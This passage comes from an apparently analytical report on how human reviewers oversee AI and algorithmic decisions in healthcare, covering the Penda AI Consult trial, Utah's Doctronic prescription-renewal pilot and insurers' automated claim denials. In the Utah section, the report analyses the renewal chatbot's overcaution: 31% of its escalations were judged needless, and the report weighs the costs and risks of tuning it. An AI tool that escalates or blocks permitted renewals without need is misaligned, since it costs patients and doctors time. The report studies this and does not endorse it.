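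Only 232 alerts were ignored, so they can't account for most of those 716 unjustified decisions. Even if the panel had also faulted all 195 clinicians who followed the advice completely, at least 289 of the decisions would have come from clinicians who followed it in part. In the sepsis experiment with US critical care doctors, following part of the advice was often wise because the advice was often poor. At Penda the advice was mostly good, and a clinician who fixed one problem and left another had opened the alert, as the software required, without resolving it. This is under-reliance, whereas the automation bias trials found over-reliance.

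### Why better plans did not lead to fewer failures

The simplest explanation is that treatment failure was rare. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. About 98% of the trial patients treated without the tool did well, even though raters in the earlier study had found treatment errors in more than half of such visits. Most of those errors evidently do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks.

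Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000 patients. That was very optimistic, because if the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors and failures fall by the same proportion, the drop would be less than three per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The result rules out a large benefit, but a small one remains quite possible.

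The trial may also have tested a weaker version of the programme, because the researchers added no incentives and did not enforce use of the tool. The earlier study had shown much smaller effects before coaching began. Many of the same clinicians probably took part in both studies. Any who had used AI Consult until April and were then assigned to work without it would have brought what they had learned into the comparison group.

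The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Raters who see only the record can't tell whether a clinician examined the patient better or just wrote more down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers saw a patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

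Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The health workers, whose job was to filter the model's advice, followed about a third of its recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They had less training than Penda's clinical officers, used a different tool, and knew that their plans would not affect treatment, so the finding may not apply in Nairobi. It is consistent with one part of the Kenyan trial, though, in which the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got antibiotics correctly or whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment.

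The trial's outcome measure may also have missed some good care. In the earlier study, patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the drugs they came for. A clinician who rightly refuses an antibiotic may therefore see more patients return with the same cough, and the trial could count those visits as failures.

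Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of some of the most valuable corrections. Njeri remembers a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She was about to treat him for a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, a phone call 14 days later might well have recorded a cold that got better.

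## Utah's AI prescription renewals: full review first, then samples

A pilot in Utah reverses the roles at Penda, where clinicians write the prescriptions and the AI tool comments on them. In Utah, a chatbot made by the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's prescription, and a doctor checks the decision. Since the launch in January 2026, a doctor has had to approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so the hold rate is 100%. The plan is for doctors to check renewals after they have gone out, and later to check only a sample. The pilot therefore raises the question of how much evidence is enough to stop reviewing every case, which the other programmes have not had to answer.

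Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive such rules for an individual company if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

### Renewing a prescription by chat

Doctronic charges $4 per refill, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The tool can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. The list runs from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids. The tool is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

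The steps come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The patient first proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, other medicines and supplements, and any blood tests the drug requires.

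The tool must refer a case to a doctor if the request falls outside its guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests the drug is causing problems. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if they have concerns. Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the last person able to stop a wrong one before the patient takes the drug.

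Even a doctor who reviews every case depends heavily on what the chatbot has gathered. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the office explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not laboratory results, hospital notes or new diagnoses. For example, a patient on an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug unsafe. A doctor reviewing Doctronic's cases might never see a record like the old ultrasound report that settled Mr Osei's case.

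The office considered requiring access to the full record, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share it or have a free video visit. It argued that a requirement would shut out many people who need the service, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give a 30-day emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. The comparison is only partly fair, because an emergency refill just covers a gap, while Doctronic's renewals can last 90 days and patients can repeat them, up to a limit. The office conceded in the memo that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

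### Three phases, and two accounts of the second

The signed agreement sets out the following plan. In every phase, escalated cases still go to a doctor.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Is the renewal held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Yes |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | No |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | No |

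Press accounts differ on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reads the contract as requiring doctors to review every decision afterwards. The contract supports the second account, as does the state's April letter to its medical licensing board, which describes a clinician's review "soon after the prescription is issued". Phase two covers 1,000 patients, so about 100 would be reviewed under the first account and all 1,000 under the second.

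Reviewing a renewal a few days late is still useful, because the patient will have most of a 90-day supply left when the doctor phones. It is less useful for a patient on a blood thinner who has just started taking ibuprofen and could have a serious bleed within days.

The state has since changed how the pilot moves from phase one to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. MedBound Times had described much the same rule in January, although the signed agreement did not contain it. The office also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

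### What Doctronic's own doctors found

In May the state published results from the first five months. The tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget also reports, escalated the other 28%. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious.

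Converted into 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| The tool's decision | The doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor called it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure could not have been lower than the 91%, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved. A second review could therefore add approvals but not remove any. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned one in ten, both doctors would have approved only about 82% of the tool's recommendations. The 91% is the better measure of agreement with a single reviewer, while the 97% is useful mainly for showing that neither doctor would approve 3% of the recommended renewals.

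The tool seems to select cases sensibly. If "overly cautious" means the doctor would have renewed the drug, doctors would have approved about 742 of the 1,000 requests. Doctors would then have agreed with 74% of the renewals made by a tool that renewed everything, compared with 91% of Doctronic's.

However, all of these doctors worked with Doctronic, which needs good results to move to the next phase. Many of these decisions are close, so even an honest reviewer who wants the product to succeed may give it the benefit of the doubt. If they saw the tool's recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias could have raised agreement further. They also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss an error caused by a question it failed to ask.

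*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, makes the stronger claim that doctors agree with the tool as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because second doctors saw only disputed cases, where disagreement is most likely. In a fair test, two independent doctors would judge the same random cases without seeing the tool's decision.

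The state has begun an independent review, but no result appears to be public yet. The evidence on harm so far is mildly reassuring. About three months after the launch, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements between tool and doctor as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the tool found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

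### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate may be zero, but it may also be high enough to matter. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

By the usual 95% standard, finding no serious errors in 250 cases rules out serious-error rates above about 1.2%, but not lower rates. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. At a rate of 1.2%, about 12 of the next 1,000 renewals would contain a serious error, and in phase two all 12 would go out before a doctor saw them. If doctors then found no serious errors in those 1,000 either, the limit for all 1,250 would fall to about 0.24%, which is a much better basis for reducing review.

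This calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 70%, the true rate of serious errors could be about 1.7% even if they find none in 250 cases.

The original rule also treated all renewals alike. If only ten of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, a clean record among those ten would be compatible with a serious error rate as high as 26%, yet blood thinners could still have moved to phase two. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group is therefore an improvement. However, the new rule is weaker in one respect, because it counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic says many people come back for a second or third renewal. Repeat renewals for one person are likely to be missing the same information, so they give the state less evidence than the same number of renewals for different people.

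### What a monthly sample would miss

In phase three, doctors would review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The table shows how likely a random sample is to include at least one serious error if the tool issues 1,000 renewals a month.

| True rate of serious error | Errors per month | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Chance that a 10% sample includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5% | 10% |
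| 1.2% | 12 | 46% | 72% |
| 5% | 50 | 93% | Over 99% |

Doctors reviewing such a sample would quickly notice a software update that went badly wrong, but smaller changes would take much longer to detect. If the error rate doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%, a 10% sample would contain two or three errors a month on average instead of one or two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably from one month's figures. After a year, doctors would have found about 29 errors instead of 14, a clear difference, but by then nearly 300 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal.

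The audit sample also does very little for individual patients. At a 1.2% error rate, doctors reviewing a 10% sample would see about one of the 12 errors each month, and only after the prescription had gone out. The state can use the sample to decide whether to bring back full review, but sampling cannot replace the protection of full review.

A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size, because the sample's value depends on how many cases it contains. At 100 renewals a month, a 10% sample is only ten cases. A better rule would set a minimum number of cases and draw more of them from the riskier drugs, since a doctor who checks vitamin C renewals is unlikely to find anything serious.

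### Tuning the tool to escalate less

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations its doctors thought unnecessary. There is a good case for this, because a needless escalation takes up a doctor's time and, once most renewals go straight to the pharmacy, may leave a patient waiting while their tablets run out. The state's slides, however, describe the tool's overcaution as "good".

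Loosening the rules, like lowering a confidence threshold, usually releases some cases that a doctor should have seen. Suppose a new setting releases 60 of the 87 needless escalations in the table and 10 of the 193 justified ones. Doctors would have 70 fewer cases to handle, most of which they didn't need to see. But the share of renewals that should have gone to a doctor would rise from about 3% to 4%, and reliably detecting that rise from a sample of 100 renewals a month would probably take two years or more.

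The office says in its FAQ that agreements are written so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". But Doctronic charges $4 per refill and has to provide doctors for escalated cases, so it should save money when there are fewer of them. The agreement also lists the share of requests the tool approves as a benchmark in all three phases, but sets no target for it.

The state could reduce the risk by having independent doctors decide which escalations were needless. It could also require a new full review for the affected drugs after any significant change in the settings, since the 250 prescriptions doctors had already checked would have come from an earlier version of the tool.

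### The licensing board's letter

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

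The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the tool proved unsafe. It also invited the board to look at the data as they came in.

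This is a reasonable answer for phase one, when a doctor can stop any renewal before it goes out. It does not settle the board's main objection, which applies most strongly to the phases when no doctor sees most renewals before the patient takes the drug. In the launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a state senator says that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment", which describes phase one much better than phase three. Even in the later phases, each prescription will carry a doctor's name because, under the FAQ, a renewal counts as approved if the tool follows a protocol set by doctors.

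Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points to the limited evidence from before the launch. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task from renewing long-term drugs. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. Stanford's summary adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, an opportunity that automatic renewal would remove. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

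The board's letter compares the tool with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal. But according to the office's memo, covering clinicians in ordinary practice often work through a queue of requests and give each one limited attention. If that is the real alternative, an AI tool with a serious error rate of 1% could be better or worse than current care, because nobody has measured the comparable rate for ordinary renewals in Utah. The independent reviewers could measure it by judging a set of ordinary renewals alongside Doctronic's, using the same standard and without knowing which are which.

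The criticism has already changed the pilot. The office and the board now have a joint working group, and the May memo proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results on file. These rules are sensible for high-stakes cases, but requiring laboratory results undercuts the memo's claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

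### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that, as of July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Extensions are not automatic, and it is unclear whether the office has granted Doctronic one.

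Utah widened the programme in October by approving three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Utah has also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

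The rules for tools that start new treatments are stricter than those for Doctronic. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes out. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews only if doctors agree with the tool at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the tool has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. After a serious adverse event, every case goes back to full review. It is important to define agreement in advance, because Doctronic's recommended renewals would miss the 95% requirement if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) but meet it if approval by either doctor were enough (97%).

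## Insurance denials: doctors' signatures on algorithmic decisions

In Utah, a doctor checks an AI tool's decision to give patients more of a drug. At American health insurers, doctors check decisions to refuse payment, and software often selects the claims to refuse. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons, so in principle the insurer holds each of these denials until a clinician has looked at the case.

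An insurance denial refuses payment but doesn't forbid treatment, so the patient's doctor can still go ahead and a patient with enough money can still pay. For everyone else, the effect depends on when the denial comes. A denial after a blood test leaves the patient with a bill, one during a nursing home stay may force the patient to leave, and one before an operation may prevent it. US medical device rules exempt software that only handles claims and billing, so any safeguards have to come mainly from insurance law and contracts.

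### 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary" in a letter signed by one of its doctors. In a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

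Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than most of the AI tools in hospitals. It uses a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. The software can automatically approve claims that match the list, and it sends the rest for denial to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

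Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors over the same two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. It also said that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews never deny care because they happen after the patient has had the service. Cigna did review van Terheyden's claim after the blood test, but a patient who has just paid an unexpected $350 may well skip the next test.

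Average seconds per case is a useful but rough warning sign. The average would also be 1.2 seconds if a doctor read one file in a hundred for two minutes and signed the other 99 instantly. A fast review can also still be a real one. In the German breast screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal", but they were looking at the scans themselves. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors did not have the patient record in front of them, so they would not have learned why van Terheyden's doctor wanted the test even if they had spent ten minutes on the same screen.

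### Why nobody opened the file

The main reason was cost. Usually, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, which can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them.

In 2014, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A few hundred dollars for each review would have exceeded that saving. Requiring doctors to actually review each case therefore protects patients by catching wrong denials and by making small ones too expensive to pursue, while signing denials in batches removes both protections.

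Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a formal quota, but a doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow. Wrong denials, by contrast, were unlikely to be challenged, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Van Terheyden did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overruled Cigna, which then paid the $350 bill. The mistake cost the company little beyond that amount.

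### Does a simple mismatch need a doctor?

A reasonable defence of Cigna's system is that when a claim pairs a test with a diagnosis for which the test is useless, the codes alone are enough to justify denial, and paying a doctor to read the file only makes insurance more expensive. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna has said that it uses technology to verify coding. In its court answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Muney said that the list identified claims the company had a right to deny.

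The defence works for clerical errors, since no doctor needs to examine a bill that lists the same blood test twice. Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims, but it does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, which a pair of codes often can't show. Doctors order many tests to find out what is wrong, so the diagnosis that would justify a test may not exist until the result comes back.

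An insurer could test this defence by reviewing the files for 500 random mismatches and counting how many of the tests were justified. If only five were, the defence would be good, and the insurer could honestly call the mismatches a coding problem and ask for corrected claims. If 100 were, the same error rate would mean 60,000 wrong denials among the 300,000. Cigna does not appear to have published such a count.

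The courts have not settled it either. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, accusing it of rejecting claims without the individual review that state law requires. In 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. He accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled three of the plaintiffs' claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two plaintiffs remain. In August 2026 the two sides reported in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients, and the trial is currently scheduled for November 2027. A second PxDx lawsuit is under way in Connecticut, where Cigna has argued that the case relies on a "misleading" news article (Law360's *Snyder et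 al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) tracks the docket).

### A predicted date for going home

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a tool that makes predictions about individual patients. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, some members move to a skilled nursing facility, and the plan pays only while they need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays with software called nH Predict, which uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay and what help they will need afterwards.

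The plaintiffs, including the estate of a member, Gene Lokken, sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment, and that it knew the model "has a 90% error rate" (complaint quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026).

If that figure comes from appeals, it covers only the denials that patients contested. In 2024, Medicare Advantage members appealed about one denial in ten and won about four in five of those appeals, according to an article linked in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). For every 1,000 denials, that is about 100 appeals and 80 reversals. If the appeals were decided correctly, somewhere between 8% and 98% of the denials were wrong, because nobody re-examined the other 900.

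In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict software makes decisions. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these doctors review each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators, by its account, use the software to plan the patient's discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still needs to be in the facility.

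Even if all of this is correct, the prediction could affect who loses cover. Suppose similar patients stayed 16 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A patient who needs 28 days might then face reviews on days 16, 20, 24 and 27. If each review carried a 5% chance of a wrong denial, the chance of at least one would be about 19%, even though no doctor had looked at the prediction. The size of this effect is unknown, because coordinators can change the dates and the company says its periodic reviews are consistent with Medicare's requirements.

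The medical directors' workload also affects how closely they can review each case. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, or 12 for every medical director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director would have time to read the files, but if each referred ten, the director would have about four minutes per case. UnitedHealth has agreed to tell the plaintiffs how many notices it issued to end cover, which should help them estimate how many cases were actually referred.

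In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws involved. The remaining contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company may therefore be able to win largely by proving that a doctor made every denial, even if some of the doctors were hasty.

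The plaintiffs will nevertheless get evidence about how the reviews worked. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions and how much it expected to save (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose records on the pay, performance evaluations and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, which could reveal whether they had output targets. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is worrying, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as software, so the figure can't show which caused it.

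The case is still far from trial. The schedule from May had it ready for trial in December 2027, but the court has since asked both sides to propose later deadlines. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The plaintiffs say members overpaid for a review they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to argue that the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, rules out damages for that overpayment.

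### What the law asks of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, was partly a response to cases like these. It bars insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. The software also can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

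Medicare Advantage has had similar rules since January 2024. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in guidance that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end payment on the prediction alone. The insurer must first check the patient's condition.

The table compares these rules with those of WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026.

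| Rule | Who must review a medical denial | What the decision must take into account | Minimum time or maximum caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified professional | The patient's history and circumstances, and the treating clinician's recommendation | None |
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | The patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes | None |
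| WISeR | A human clinician | Medicare's coverage rules | None found in CMS's published rules |

The first two rules require more than a signature, because they specify what the decision must take into account. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has clearly not considered 50 medical histories, but one who opens each file for 15 seconds and ticks "history considered" would be much harder to catch. By contrast, the US rules on cervical smears limit a screener to 100 slides a day, which an inspector can check.

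States already had general requirements for thorough review when Cigna was using PxDx. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and its former insurance commissioner told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly meet that standard. Maryland's regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Yet Cigna had used the system for more than a decade. A former executive recalled worrying about a "legal gray zone" and getting approval from the company's lawyers. The legal standards did little for patients while nobody outside the company was checking how long the reviews took.

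Washington, Texas and Arizona have their own limits on denials by AI alone, according to *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a post on Artificer Health's company blog. These laws do not protect patients in the federal pilot, which operates in all three states.

### WISeR's first year

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) brings AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare, which had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. It operates in six states, each with its own private contractor, and covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain.

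A doctor can ask the contractor for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. If the contractor rejects an advance request and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, but the denial can be appealed (Congressional Record document, reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026).

The most informative figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Of every 100 requests, physicians reviewed 38 and approved 22 of those (58%). They clearly did more than sign, since signing alone would have left approvals at 62%. The increase also suggests that the first stage was far too strict, although some requesting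 doctors may have sent in better paperwork in the meantime. The figures do not show whether the 16 remaining refusals were right.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found a 12% refusal rate for standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025. A rate of 16% is somewhat higher, as one would expect in a programme that applies only to suspect services.

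Washington State looks worse. Its contractor, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The total number of denials is unclear. EFF says that two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in those three months, while Terzo, citing records from the same lawsuit, reports 5,944 denials by two contractors.

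CMS later made Virtix submit a correction plan, citing its failure to meet the 72-hour limit for contractors' decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The delays hurt patients. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20 (OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026)). But a deadline without any standard for the review gives a backlogged contractor a reason to read less of each file.

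In Ohio, the contractor told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This may have cost Medicare some money, but it was a sensible default for patients because it kept an unfinished system from blocking anyone's treatment.

The contractors' pay is another concern, because they can earn up to 20% of the savings from denied care, according to Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. They get nothing for a denial that is overturned on appeal, and CMS may reclaim money already paid. They also bear the cost of reviewing repeat requests, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. PxDx seems to have had no comparable penalties for a wrong signature. But if patients appealed as rarely, and won as often, as in Medicare Advantage, contractors would still keep their payment for 92% of denials,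 including any wrong ones that nobody contested. EFF found that low quality scores, which are supposed to discourage bad decisions, reduce a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%.

CMS does not appear to have published how many WISeR denials patients have appealed or had overturned. Members of Congress asked for the appeal figures in a June letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). A House committee voted that month to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of the programme. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

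## What makes a review able to change the decision

Cigna's medical directors could approve any claim, and no denial went out without their signature. But they had 1.2 seconds per claim and no patient file, so their authority had very little effect on decisions. Duke's nurses had the file and more time, but could not overrule a doctor. The six live programmes each give reviewers a different combination of authority, time and access to patient files.

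| | Opioids (VHA) | Breast screening panels | Sepsis (Duke) | Primary care (Penda) | Renewals (Utah, phase one) | Insurance (Cigna's PxDx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag | Very high predicted risk | A person or the AI tool finds the scan suspicious | High predicted risk, or signs of sepsis | Software objects to the clinician's notes | Nothing; doctors review every renewal | Claim does not match a list |
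| Does action wait? | No | Yes | Only the warning waits | Until the clinician opens the alert | Yes | Yes, the denial waits for a signature |
| Who reviews | A team at the medical centre | Two or more expert readers | A nurse, then the emergency doctor | The treating clinician | A doctor working with the company | A doctor working for the insurer |
| Independent? | Mostly | Partly; first readers may sit on the panel | Yes | No | Not of the company | No, and scored on speed |
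| Time available | Whatever staff can spare | Days | Minutes to hours | Part of a visit of 10 to 12 minutes | Not published | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Power to stop the action | Recommends changes | Decides on recall | Nurse can only persuade | Full | Can refuse a renewal | Can approve the claim |
| Feedback on outcomes | Too little, according to staff | Little on dismissed AI flags | Weekly figures on treatment steps | Own rate of unresolved alerts | Agreement with the tool | Few patients appeal |

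These programmes treat different problems and measure different results, so nobody can rank them, but reviewers changed decisions when the action waited for their review and they had the time and power to intervene. The London panels stopped nearly three-quarters of the AI tool's false recalls, and Utah's first doctors questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. At the VHA, where prescriptions did not wait for review, most of the required reviews had not happened after about four months. If the prescriptions had been held, patients would have called about the delay and someone would have noticed the missing reviews.

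A review can change decisions without improving them, and the London panels also turned down 93 women with cancer. Comparisons within one programme are more informative because fewer other things differ. UCHealth saw no improvement when its sepsis alerts went to busy ward staff, but patients got antibiotics faster after it sent the alerts to dedicated nurses instead. Penda's clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved after managers coached them.

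### Seven conditions and the evidence for them

In the next table, "trial" means that researchers randomly assigned something close to the condition. "Observation" means that they compared people or programmes that already differed, or one programme before and after a change.

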